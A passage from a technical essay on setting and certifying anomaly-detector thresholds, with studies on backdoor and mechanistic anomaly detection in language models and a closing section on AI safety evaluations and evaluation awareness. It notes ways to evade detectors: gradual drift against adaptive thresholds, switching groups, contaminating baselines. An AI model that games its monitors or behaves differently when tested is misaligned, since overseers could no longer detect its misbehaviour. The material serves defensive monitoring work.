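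The random seed in the released configuration also gave unusually good results. Among the seeds tested, it had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't explain why, but they recommend reporting results over many draws. In every draw they tested, MTK caught less than 20% of at least one family of 50 or more prompts.

The right mix of normal cases differs between the calibration set and the reference set. The calibration set should match the proportions in live use, because the threshold depends on the overall spread of scores. A reference set may need more of the rare kinds. For the pump detector that scores a clip by its distance to the nearest stored clip, ten clips of an unusual but healthy speed may be enough to stop false alarms at that speed, while a thousand duplicates of the usual speed add nothing. Proportions matter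 more for a detector like MTK, which counts how many stored prompts of each type are nearby. A quarter of MTK's harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a collection of difficult harmless requests, which probably make up a much smaller share of ordinary traffic.

### Trusted examples that are easier than live ones

Sometimes an operator can check only the simplest cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using language models trained to answer questions correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, and by a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model judges whether a sum is right. With Bob in the prompt, it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high. Each question also has a difficulty, which for addition is the size of the smaller of the two numbers being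 added.

Their detector used only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of the data set as baseline data. At each layer of the model, a probe estimated whether the statement in the question was true. The researchers listed these estimates for each question and measured how far the list was from the baseline average, allowing for the usual spread and correlations. They then tested whether this distance separated Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC was nearly perfect on most tasks and lowest on those where the models' answers for Alice and Bob barely differed.

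These results may be too favourable, because every normal question in the reference set contained the same name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were partly picking up the unfamiliar name Bob, so they used 16 names for normal behaviour and 16 for faulty behaviour. The trusted questions contained four of the normal names, and the test questions contained twelve others of each type. In a comparison using Mistral and one detector, detection with the extra names was worse or no better on every task except modular addition. A detector can look better than it is when the reference data share an irrelevant feature that the anomalies lack.

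Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors. The table shows the average AUROC across these detectors for six tasks on which both models had learned the faulty behaviour.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |

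Detection was good on arithmetic but close to chance on the other two tasks for at least one model. Switching detectors seldom helped much, because tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the rest.

The population task had an especially poor baseline. The task is to say whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and the easy questions are about the largest cities, so the right answer was "yes" for the easy normal questions and "no" for the hard ones. The detectors did no better than guessing on Llama, but they did well on Mistral despite the same mismatch, so the mismatch alone can't explain the failure on Llama.

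Neither study measured false-alarm rates, which is a serious gap. The AUROC compares hard normal questions with hard anomalous ones, but an operator who trusts only easy questions has to use those to set the threshold. Suppose scores average 0 for easy normal questions, 3 for hard normal ones and 6 for hard anomalous ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC on hard questions would be an excellent 0.98, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms on easy questions would flag 91% of the hard normal ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this situation.

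One remedy is to pay experts to verify some hard cases, then use those cases only for calibration. The detector can keep using easy cases as its reference set. If even a few dozen verified hard cases are too expensive, the operator needs one of the methods for recalibrating from a handful of examples.

### When the live data contain anomalies

Live data are more realistic than clean, curated data, but they may include the anomalies that the operator wants to catch. This problem is called contamination, and it affects the two sets differently.

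In the calibration set, contamination usually makes the threshold too high. Suppose a share c of the calibration cases are hidden anomalies, all scoring above every normal case. If c is less than α, the threshold flags the following share of normal cases:

(α − c) / (1 − c)

With α at 5% and c at 1%, the false-alarm rate is 4.0%, only slightly below α. If c rises to 5%, the threshold sits at the boundary between the normal cases and the anomalies, and the rate falls to zero. Detection suffers more when α is smaller than c. With α at 1% and c at 5%, the threshold flags only the top fifth of the hidden anomalies, so the detector would miss about 80% of similar ones in live use. Anomalies that score like normal cases barely affect the threshold, but the detector can't catch them anyway.

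Anomalies in the baseline matter when they are at least about as common as the nominal false-alarm rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of live traffic is clean enough for a 1% threshold, which would flag 0.99% of normal requests. The same sample would be useless for a 0.01% threshold. An operator should also be wary of sampling during an attack, when the share of attacks may be far higher than usual.

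Anomalous clips in the reference set make the detector treat some anomalies as normal. If one stored clip comes from a pump with a worn bearing, other clips of worn bearings will be close to it and get low anomaly scores. Detectors that average over the whole reference set should be less sensitive to a single bad clip.

Keenan and colleagues measured this effect with their backdoor detector, using a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detector makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how the model's loss (its measure of error) changes on each image. Losses on normal images tend to rise and fall with losses on the trusted reference images, but losses on images with a trigger don't. The researchers added images with triggers to the reference set and measured the AUROC for finding other images with triggers.

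| Contamination of the reference set | Average over all images | Best-matching class | Best-matching class, stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, because the model processes the two triggers differently. When the contamination used the same trigger, the best version became the worst. At 5% contamination, it scored a triggered image below a normal one in 12.2% of comparisons, up from 0.3%, possibly because it uses the best-matching class. If all the triggered images counted towards one of the ten classes, they would make up about a third of that class.

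Keenan and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates realistic levels of impurity. That seems fair for accidental contamination, since 5% is a lot when attacks are rare. The conclusion is less reassuring if an attacker can send enough traffic to fill part of the sample. The experiment also covers only one image model and one type of trigger, and it reports only AUROC, so the loss at a strict threshold could be larger. Checking outputs isn't always enough to prevent contamination because, as the researchers point out, their method needs reference cases where the model's internal computation was normal, and an ordinary-looking answer doesn't prove that it was.

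An operator can reduce contamination in the calibration set by reading the cases with the highest scores, since those determine the threshold. With 3,000 cases and a nominal rate of 1%, this means reading perhaps the top 50. The operator should remove only confirmed anomalies. If someone deletes the top 2% of a clean calibration set as a precaution and then sets a 1% threshold on the rest, the threshold will flag about 3% of normal cases, because the deleted cases were unusual but harmless and similar ones will keep arriving.

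Contaminated live data can be useful if the operator keeps them separate from the trusted examples. Johnston and colleagues gave some detectors the unlabelled test questions as well as the trusted ones, so that the detectors could look for directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data. The best of these had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best detectors that used only trusted data. However, anomalies were common in that test, and rare ones would add little to the variation in the test data.

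### How many cases certify a threshold

The ranking rule limits the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. To certify a threshold computed from one particular set, the operator needs to show with confidence 1 − δ that its true false-alarm rate is at most α.

Suppose the operator puts the threshold at the highest of m independent calibration scores. The true rate exceeds α only if all m scores are below the score that a share α of normal live cases exceed, and the chance of that is (1 − α)^m. This is the expression already used for a test that raises no alarms. Requiring it to be at most δ and solving for m gives

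m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, the minimum sizes are therefore the same as for that test: 59 normal cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/α. Although 99 cases are enough for the average guarantee at 1%, setting the threshold at their highest score gives only a 63% chance that the true rate is at most 1%.

Deng worked out these limits for the industrial photographs, using 150 normal images for calibration. As in Gao's audit, the certified threshold is the lowest calibration score that gives at least 95% confidence. The last column uses the ranking argument to show the false-alarm rate that such a threshold would have on average.

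| Target rate | Certified threshold with 150 images | Confidence | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9th-highest score | 96.9% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 3rd-highest score | 98.2% | 2.0% |
| 2% | Highest score | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | None | 77.9% at most | – |
| 0.1% | None | 13.9% at most | – |

With 150 images, the lowest rate that can be certified is 1.98%. Setting the threshold at the highest calibration score gives only 77.9% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, so 1% cannot be certified with any threshold chosen from these scores.

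Certified thresholds are conservative, so they detect fewer anomalies. Deng's target was 10%, but the average false-alarm rates on new normal images were between 4.8% and 6.8% across three detectors and three imaging methods, close to the 6.0% in the table. Adding calibration cases narrows the gap between the target and the average rate slowly. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% target, the certified threshold is the fifth-highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The rule that controls only the average would use the tenth-highest score, which gives an average rate of 1.0% and catches more anomalies. An operator who has promised a customer a maximum rate needs the certified threshold, but someone managing a reviewer's workload may prefer the rule that controls the average.

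A certified threshold can still produce a false-alarm rate above its target, since the method allows a 5% chance of failure. Deng tested two detectors on the magnetic tiles, each with three random splits of the data. One detector had false-alarm rates of 12.3%, 4.8% and 5.2% against a target of 10%. The share of defective parts that raise an alarm can vary even more. For the detector with the 68.7% overlap rate, it ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% across three splits, while the AUROC hardly changed. Each split changed the reference images as well as the calibration images, so the threshold may not be the only cause of this variation.

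A sample that is just large enough is the most vulnerable to contamination, because its single highest score becomes the threshold. If one live request in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 2,995 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. An attack that scores above every normal request would set the threshold, and the detector would miss all attacks that score lower. The operator should check the top scores by hand and collect some spare requests, because without spares, removing even one request would leave the sample too small to certify 0.1%.

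### Counting only independent cases

The formula counts independent cases, which may be far fewer than the records in a file. Gao notes that exchangeability alone isn't enough for this kind of guarantee. Suppose an engineer records 299 clips of a pump during one quiet week. The clips may be exchangeable with each other and with any other clip from that week. But if background noise varies from week to week, they are closer to one observation than to 299 for estimating the false-alarm rate over a year.

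Deng recommends calibrating on whole batches, or another independent unit, if images within a batch resemble each other. If each batch has k images and the correlation between them is ρ, then m images carry roughly as much information as m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. With 300 images in batches of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 81, which is enough to certify 5% but far too few for 1%. The documentation for the magnetic tiles doesn't say whether images with related file names came from the same production run, so Deng's own guarantees depend on the assumption that the images are independent.

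Setting a separate threshold for each group multiplies the number of cases needed. With the 24 combinations of language, user group and software version from the earlier example, certifying a 1% rate in each takes 24 × 299, or 7,176 cases. Even then, each threshold has a 5% chance of failure, so one or more of the 24 may well be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all of them at once, the operator can divide δ by 24, which raises the minimum to 615 cases per combination, or 14,760 in total. Most operators will have to merge groups or accept a higher target rate.

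Reference sets can often be smaller. When Keenan and colleagues varied the number of trusted images from 50 to 2,500, one version of their detector had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 images and improved little beyond 250. Their method also uses a second set of clean images for a different part of the calculation, with 2,500 in the main experiments on that data set. For the industrial photographs, Deng used 300 normal images as the reference set, 150 for calibration and 200 to measure the false-alarm rate. Moving 150 images from the reference set to the calibration set would have given 300 calibration images, just enough to certify a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator would need to test whether the detectors work as well with half the reference images.

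## Correcting a mismatch that cannot be avoided

Sometimes an operator can't collect baseline data that match live use, perhaps because the service hasn't launched, winter hasn't come, or checking enough live cases is impractical. The operator can still correct the threshold or the scores. The table lists five remedies, roughly in order of how much the operator must know about live use to apply each one.

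| Remedy | What the operator must know |
|---|---|
| A threshold for each group | Which group each live case belongs to |
| Weighted p-values | How common each kind of normal case is in live use |
| Negative controls | Some cases that are certainly harmless and have passed through the live system |
| Recalibration | A few live cases that someone has checked |
| Adaptive thresholds | A continuous record of live scores, and whether a change in them is harmless |

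### A threshold for each group

The detector in the chat and coding example flagged 0.5% of normal chat requests and 10% of normal coding requests, so its overall false-alarm rate depended on the mix. Suppose the operator instead sets one threshold on chat calibration cases and another on coding calibration cases, each for a rate of 1%. If w is the share of coding requests,

overall false-alarm rate = (1 − w) × 1% + w × 1% = 1%

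This holds for every w, so the operator doesn't need to know or predict the live mix.

Separate thresholds also change which anomalies the detector catches. Suppose normal scores average 0 for chat and 1 for coding, anomalies average 3 points higher than normal cases in the same group, and all standard deviations are 1. If live requests are half chat and half coding, both designs below have an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

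| | One threshold (3.08) | Separate thresholds (2.33 and 3.33) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, chat | 0.1% | 1% |
| False alarms, coding | 1.9% | 1% |
| Anomalies caught, chat | 47% | 75% |
| Anomalies caught, coding | 82% | 75% |

Separate thresholds catch more anomalies here unless more than about 80% of the anomalies are in coding requests. They also give an attacker a reason to switch groups. If pasting in a few lines of code makes a chat request count as coding without changing its score, an attack that scores 3 goes undetected.

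The remedy fails when scores change within a group. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, provide a close analogy from drug research. Their models predict a molecule's properties by giving a set of possible answers, which should miss the true answer at a chosen rate. A miss corresponds to a false alarm, as it did with the airfoils. The researchers tested the models on the 15% of molecules whose structures were farthest from the average. In the data set on inhibiting HIV, the miss rate differed from the chosen rate by 18.5 percentage points on average when they used one threshold for all molecules. With a threshold calibrated on active molecules alone, the miss rate for active molecules was still off by 18.3 points. Knowing the class didn't help because the unfamiliar molecules scored differently even within their own class.

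### Weighting the calibration cases

A group may have too few calibration cases to support its own threshold. The operator can then pool the groups and give more weight to the cases that are under-represented. Suppose a calibration set has 90 short prompts and 10 long ones, while live use is half and half. The share of short prompts falls from 90% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Each long prompt gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted conformal p-value is

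p = (total weight of calibration cases scoring at least as high + w) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w)

where w is the weight of the new case. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Now suppose three long calibration prompts, and no short ones, score higher than a long live prompt. The live prompt's ordinary p-value is 4/101, or 0.04, which raises an alarm at a nominal rate of 5%. Its weighted p-value is (3 × 5 + 5)/(100 + 5), or 0.19, which doesn't. If the operator compared the live prompt only with the ten long calibration prompts, its p-value would be 4/11, or 0.36. The weighted p-value is lower because it ranks the prompt within live traffic as a whole, where half the prompts are short. Weighting therefore corrects the overall false-alarm rate, but most of the false alarms may still affect people who write long prompts.

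The weights work because they account for how likely each prompt is to be the live one. If the 100 calibration prompts were shuffled together with one normal live prompt, and all 101 came from the same population, each would be equally likely to be the live one. Here, each long prompt is nine times as likely to be the live one as each short prompt. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that this probability is always proportional to the prompt's weight. The weighted p-value adds up the probabilities of the prompts that score at least as high as the live one, so a normal live prompt has p ≤ α with probability at most α.

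Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and sometimes a single summary figure is enough to calculate them. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that calibrates a model for a second hospital, which won't disclose which of its patients have a sensitive attribute. If the hospitals differ only in how common that attribute is, the first can compute the weights from the share of the second's patients who have it.

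When the operator doesn't know what has changed, a classifier can estimate the weights. The operator trains it to distinguish calibration cases from a sample of live cases, and the weight of a case is proportional to

(estimated probability that the case is live) / (1 − that probability)

In the airfoil experiment, weights estimated with two kinds of classifier both gave miss rates of 9.0%, almost the same as the 9.2% with the true weights. But the test was easy, because the data had only five features and the researchers had created the shift using the same formula that one of the classifiers assumes. Even so, the other classifier was sometimes completely certain that a case came from the shifted set, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

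This problem is serious for anomaly detection because the new case's own weight is in the numerator of its p-value. Suppose an attack looks like nothing in the calibration set, so the classifier gives it a 0.99 probability of being live. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of calibration and live cases, the attack's weight is 99. With a total calibration weight of 100, its p-value is at least 99/199, or about 0.5, even if its anomaly score is the highest ever recorded. The operator should cap the weights well below 99, or base them on a few features that an anomaly is unlikely to change.

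### What weighting can't correct

The support condition requires that every kind of case that occurs in live use also be possible in the calibration data. If the calibration set came from a source with no long prompts, the weight for long prompts would be 0.5 divided by zero. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that reweighting can't correct for regions that the calibration data don't cover.

Reweighting requires each kind of normal case to score the same way in the baseline and live data, because it corrects only for changes in how common each kind is. Weighting by more features makes this requirement easier to satisfy, but it also makes the weights harder to estimate and increases the chance that some combination of feature values in the live data is missing from the baseline.

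Even when both conditions hold, unequal weights reduce the information in the calibration set. A common formula for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 100 prompts, the effective sample size is 10,000/278, or about 36. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running the ordinary method, without any shift, on a random subset of the effective size. The miss rates varied from trial to trial about as much as they did with the full weighted set, so the formula was a good guide to the extra uncertainty.

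Weighting also raises the smallest possible p-value. In the example, a long prompt that outscores all the others has a weighted p-value of 5/105, or 0.048, compared with 1/101 without weights. A long prompt can therefore trigger an alarm at a nominal rate of 5%, but not at 1%. An operator with the same proportions of short and long prompts would need 495 calibration cases for a long prompt to trigger an alarm at 1%.

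In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) measured the size of this drawback. They ran 20 trials on each of nine standard data sets, with anomalies making up about 5% of the test cases, and aimed to keep the false discovery rate at 10%. The table gives the average share of anomalies caught on five of the data sets. The last column shows results for a smoothed version of the weighted p-value.

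| Data set | Calibration cases | Ordinary | Weighted | Weighted and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDBC (breast tumours) | 178 | 28% | 0% | 35% |
| Breast Cancer (Wisconsin) | 222 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Cardio | 827 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 7.7% |

On WDBC, the ordinary method was already close to its limit. It tests all 92 cases together and flags k of them only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.1/92. With 178 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/179, so the method cannot flag any case unless at least six reach that value. The test set had only about five anomalies, so results swung between catching most of them and catching none, and a small increase in the smallest p-value was enough to end detection. An operator who judges each case separately at 5% would lose much less.

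The researchers divided the data at random, so there was probably little shift for the weights to correct. The table shows the downside of weighting, but the experiment did not measure the benefit under a real shift.

One known way to lower the smallest p-value is to multiply the new case's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. A long prompt that outscores every calibration prompt would then get a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.048. At a nominal rate of 1%, it would raise an alarm only 21% of the time, depending entirely on the random number. On WDBC, this version of the weighted method caught 9% of anomalies.

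Hennhöfer and Preisach propose smoothing instead. They replace each calibration score with a narrow bell curve and use the weighted share of the area above the new score as its p-value, which can be as small as necessary. In their tests, the smoothed versions kept the false discovery rate within the target, with one mild exception. But they point out that the method has no finite-sample guarantee. Beyond the highest calibration score, the p-value depends on the width and shape of the bell curves, because there are no cases there to check it against. It would be unwise to rely on 100 smoothed scores for a rate of one in 1,000.

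### Weights when the two populations barely overlap

Poorly estimated weights can be worse than no weights. Laghuvarapu and colleagues compared several ways to weight their molecules, using 64 features computed by the prediction model. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the actual and nominal miss rates across nominal rates from 10% to 50%.

| Data set | No weights | Classifier weights | Capped weights | Capped weights, half the molecules excluded |
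|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Classifier weights almost solved the problem on Tox21 but increased the error on HIV by more than half. For the capped version, the researchers chose weights between 0 and 30 that made the calibration molecules resemble the test molecules as closely as possible on average. These weights reduced the error on all five data sets, but it was still 31.9 points on BBB-Martins.

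The best-looking results, in the last column, cover only the half of the test molecules that most resembled the calibration data. Chemists can reasonably test the other half in a laboratory instead. An anomaly detector can't simply leave out unfamiliar cases, because the cases least like the baseline will include many anomalies. An operator who uses this method needs another way to handle excluded cases, such as human review. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the detector by sending something strange enough to be excluded.

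### Negative controls

A negative control is a case that the operator knows is harmless and that went through the same process as the cases under test. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (Gao and Zhao, 2023) uses negative controls to analyse an experiment on mouse brain cells. Neuroscientists wanted to know which of 740 proteins in the cell membrane were more abundant after a chemical treatment. They had only one mouse for each condition, so they couldn't measure how much each protein varied by chance. But they had also measured 2,067 proteins from elsewhere in the cell, which the treatment wasn't expected to affect.

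Gao and Zhao rank each membrane protein among these 2,067 controls. Their formula is the conformal p-value with the controls as the calibration set. The controls came from the same mice and measurements, so anything that distorted the measurements should have affected both groups of proteins. A conventional test that estimated chance variation by pooling the proteins gave too many p-values near 0.5, a sign that it overestimated the variation. The p-values based on controls were spread almost evenly apart from a cluster near zero, as expected if the treatment affected only some of the proteins.

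An engineer could apply the same idea to pumps by recording a newly overhauled pump every week in the same hall as the others. If a new fan makes the hall noisier, the overhauled pump's scores will rise along with the other pumps' scores. A payment company could send its own test purchases through the live system. These would reveal changes caused by software or record-keeping, but not changes in how customers shop, because staff would be making the purchases.

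Negative controls don't need to match normal live cases perfectly. Gao and Zhao prove that the p-values remain valid if controls tend to look at least as anomalous as normal live cases, provided they are otherwise exchangeable. An operator who is unsure should therefore choose difficult harmless cases over easy ones. The detector may then miss some anomalies, but controls that score too low would make it raise too many false alarms.

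Controls can also be used to estimate what share of the alarms are false:

estimated share = n × (V + 2) / ((m + 1) × R)

Here n is the number of live cases, R is the number of those that the detector flags, m is the number of controls, and V is the number of controls flagged. Suppose a detector flags 1,500 of 100,000 live requests and 100 of 10,000 controls. The estimated share of alarms that are false is 100,000 × 102/(10,001 × 1,500), or 68%. If the controls resemble normal live requests, the operator can tell that about two thirds of the alarms are probably false without reading any of them.

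Vaccine-safety monitoring has a similar problem with its baseline. Analysts may compare the number of people who develop an illness after vaccination with the number expected from historical background rates. If doctors have begun to record diagnoses more thoroughly, or the vaccinated people are older than the historical population, many illnesses will seem to have increased. The analysts can test for this with conditions that the vaccine can't plausibly cause, such as ingrown toenails. If they check 100 such conditions at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and 20 raise an alarm, the actual rate is about 20%, and an alarm about a serious illness is much weaker evidence than it appears.

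### Recalibrating from a few live cases

If someone has checked a few live cases, the operator can use them to adjust the detector. Eight cases aren't enough to set a new threshold by ranking, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/9. But if the operator assumes that live scores have the same spread as baseline scores and differ only by a constant, the threshold can be moved by the difference between the two averages. With eight cases, the standard error of this difference is 1/√8, or about 0.35 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, an error of that size turns a nominal rate of 1% into 0.4% or 2.4%. That may be good enough for the first week after a launch, but the method doesn't correct for a wider spread in the live scores.

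*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the inputs to detectors that inspect photographs of manufactured parts. A pretrained image model divides each photograph into small cells and describes each cell with a list of numbers, called features. The detector compares these features with those of normal parts. If the factory changes its lighting, the features change and good parts look defective.

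SPARC uses up to eight photographs of good parts taken under the new conditions. For each cell, it calculates the average μ of their features and finds the directions in which the photographs differ from that average. The method treats these differences as harmless effects of the new conditions and removes them from every later photograph:

corrected f = f − V Vᵀ (f − μ)

where f is the list of features for the cell and the columns of V are the directions to remove. Suppose there are only two features, and two photographs of good parts give (3, 1) and (5, 1). The average is (4, 1), and the photographs differ only in the first feature. A new photograph with features (9, 2) becomes (4, 2), so the unusual value of the first feature disappears and the difference in the second remains. The researchers apply the same correction to the stored features of normal parts, if the detector has any, and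 don't retrain the model.

On two data sets with deliberate changes in lighting, background or viewpoint, SPARC raised the image-level AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 13.8 percentage points. PatchCore, a widely used detector, improved from 68.7% to 83.6% on one data set, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the other. On two further data sets without a deliberate shift, the changes were small and some were negative. Simpler corrections using the same eight photographs, tested on three of the detectors, raised AUROC by less than 2 points, compared with 12.9 for SPARC, so access to photographs of the new conditions does not by itself explain the gain.

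In the two-feature example, SPARC would erase a scratch that changed only the first feature. Such errors are more likely when one of the eight photographs shows a defective part, because the defect then adds a direction for the method to remove. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing up to four of the eight with photographs of defective parts. SPARC still improved the average AUROC with three such photographs, but its ability to locate defects deteriorated sooner. The eight photographs also came from the same pool as the test photographs. When the researchers excluded every test photograph that showed the same physical scene as one of the eight, the gains in AUROC were smaller, though still positive for most detectors.

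These are measures of ranking, so SPARC still needs a threshold. The operator can't set it with the same eight photographs, because the correction removes every direction in which they differ. All eight end up with exactly the average features and so get the same score, and a new photograph of a good part would probably score higher. Setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on average requires at least 19 more photographs of good parts, and certifying that rate requires 59.

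### Thresholds that follow the live scores

When conditions keep changing, an operator may want the threshold to adjust itself. A simple rule updates it after every case:

new τ = τ + γ × (a − α)

Here a is 1 if the case raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how fast the threshold moves. With α = 1% and γ = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each case without an alarm lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold is therefore stable when one case in 100 raises an alarm. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

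number of alarms = αT + (final τ − initial τ) / γ

This formula does not depend on how the live scores are distributed. If winter raises a conveyor motor's scores by one standard deviation, the operator gets about 20 extra alarms while the threshold adjusts, and then alarms return to their usual rate.

The formula also doesn't depend on whether the change is harmless. Suppose a worn bearing raises a motor's scores by five standard deviations over 50,000 clips. A fixed threshold would eventually flag more than 99% of the clips. The adaptive threshold rises with the wear, and the formula gives 500 + 5/0.05, or 600 alarms, a rate of 1.2% that nobody would notice. If the bearing failed overnight, there would be the same 100 extra alarms, but most of them would come within a few hundred clips. The slower the fault develops, the better the adaptive threshold hides it. An attacker can exploit the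 same weakness. The simulated attacks on the jet-engine monitor did this by moving its predictions gradually.

The rule also keeps the total alarm rate at 1%, not the false-alarm rate. If 3% of live requests are attacks that score higher than every normal request, the threshold rises until the detector catches only a third of the attacks.

Recalibrating only on cases that raised no alarm has the same effect as deleting the top scores from a clean calibration set, and the error grows with each reset. Suppose an operator starts with a correct 1% threshold and resets it every month at the 0.99 quantile of the previous month's unflagged scores. Even if the live population never changes and contains no anomalies, the false-alarm rate after n resets is 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, or about 12% after a year. The operator should instead recalibrate on a random sample of all cases, minus any confirmed anomalies.

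The operator can limit how much change an adaptive threshold absorbs by recording its value and requiring a human check whenever it has moved by more than a set amount since the last check. With a limit of one standard deviation, the worn bearing would trigger a check after about 10,000 clips. The limit would also stop the threshold from following a harmless winter change until someone had looked at the motor, but that delay is reasonable if failures are costly.

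### Detecting that normality has changed

An alternative is to keep the threshold fixed and test continuously whether it still suits the live data. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a test that works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

ε × p^(ε − 1)

where p is the conformal p-value of the case and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If nothing has changed and p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs. A single case with p = 0.01 isn't enough to reach it, but three in a row raise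 a stake of 1 to 125.

Even though the bets are fair, the stake usually shrinks while conditions are normal. With ε = 0.5, it typically falls by about 18% per case, although a few rare wins keep its average at 1. Suppose conditions then change so that a share √t of normal cases have p ≤ t, which raises a nominal rate of 1% to 10%. The stake would typically take about 15 cases to grow from 1 to 100. If the change came after 1,000 normal cases, it would take about 640, because the stake would first have to recover. The software that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe includes a version that keeps restarting the bets, which makes it more sensitive to late changes. These bets also detect only a shift toward smaller p-values. To detect that scores have fallen and the threshold has become too high, the operator needs a separate series of bets on large p-values.

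The 1% limit applies only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones. That condition isn't strictly met when every p-value comes from the same fixed calibration set. If that set happens by chance to give slightly too many small p-values, the stake will eventually grow even though the live population hasn't changed.

Even a valid alarm doesn't show what has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the test on a stream of 2,000 cases in which the share of anomalies rose steadily after the first 1,000, but a group of harmless new users with high scores could produce the same evidence as that rise. The researchers therefore treat recalibration as a separate decision. Before recalibrating, the operator should review a random sample of recent high-scoring cases. If a sample of 59 contains no anomalies, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the recent high-scoring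 cases are anomalous. The new calibration set should then contain only cases from after the change, because older ones would set the threshold for a mixture of old and new conditions that no longer exists.

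## Baselines in AI safety evaluations

AI developers face a similar problem with whole models. Before releasing a model, they want to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, for instance by making up web search results. They have to measure this under different conditions, so the measured rate can be as misleading as an alarm threshold set in a quiet test hall.

The baseline here is a model's misbehaviour rate, the share of its responses that a grader marks as bad. It depends on both the model and the mix of conversations, just as a false-alarm rate depends on both the detector and the mix of normal cases.

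### Difficult prompts and the previous model

One common baseline is the failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI publishes such rates in its system cards (safety reports on its models). In the card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI says it built the test around cases where its existing models responded poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

A model's failure rate on test prompts can be very different from its rate in live use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the difficult prompts in that category but in only 0.11% of live responses, about a sixtieth of the test rate.

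A developer can use difficult prompts to predict whether misbehaviour will rise or fall, but must assume that a model that does better on them will also do better on ordinary prompts. That assumption may be wrong, because the difficult prompts were chosen from older models' failures. Suppose an old model fails on 10 prompts in 100,000 and a new model fails on a different 10. If the test consists of the old model's 10 failures, the old model fails every time and the new one never does, even though both fail equally often in ordinary use.

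The other baseline is the previous model's rate of misbehaviour in live use. This rate is measured on real conversations, but using it as a baseline assumes that neither the model's behaviour nor its users will change. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the live rate of unsafe responses about self-harm barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000, but the rate for extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0.

### When the model recognises the test

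A language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Test conditions can therefore change the model's behaviour as well as the mix of cases, whereas a pump sounds the same whether or not an engineer is collecting baseline data.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share u of the cases it takes to be real and a share v of the cases it takes to be tests. If it takes a share a of all cases to be tests,

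measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

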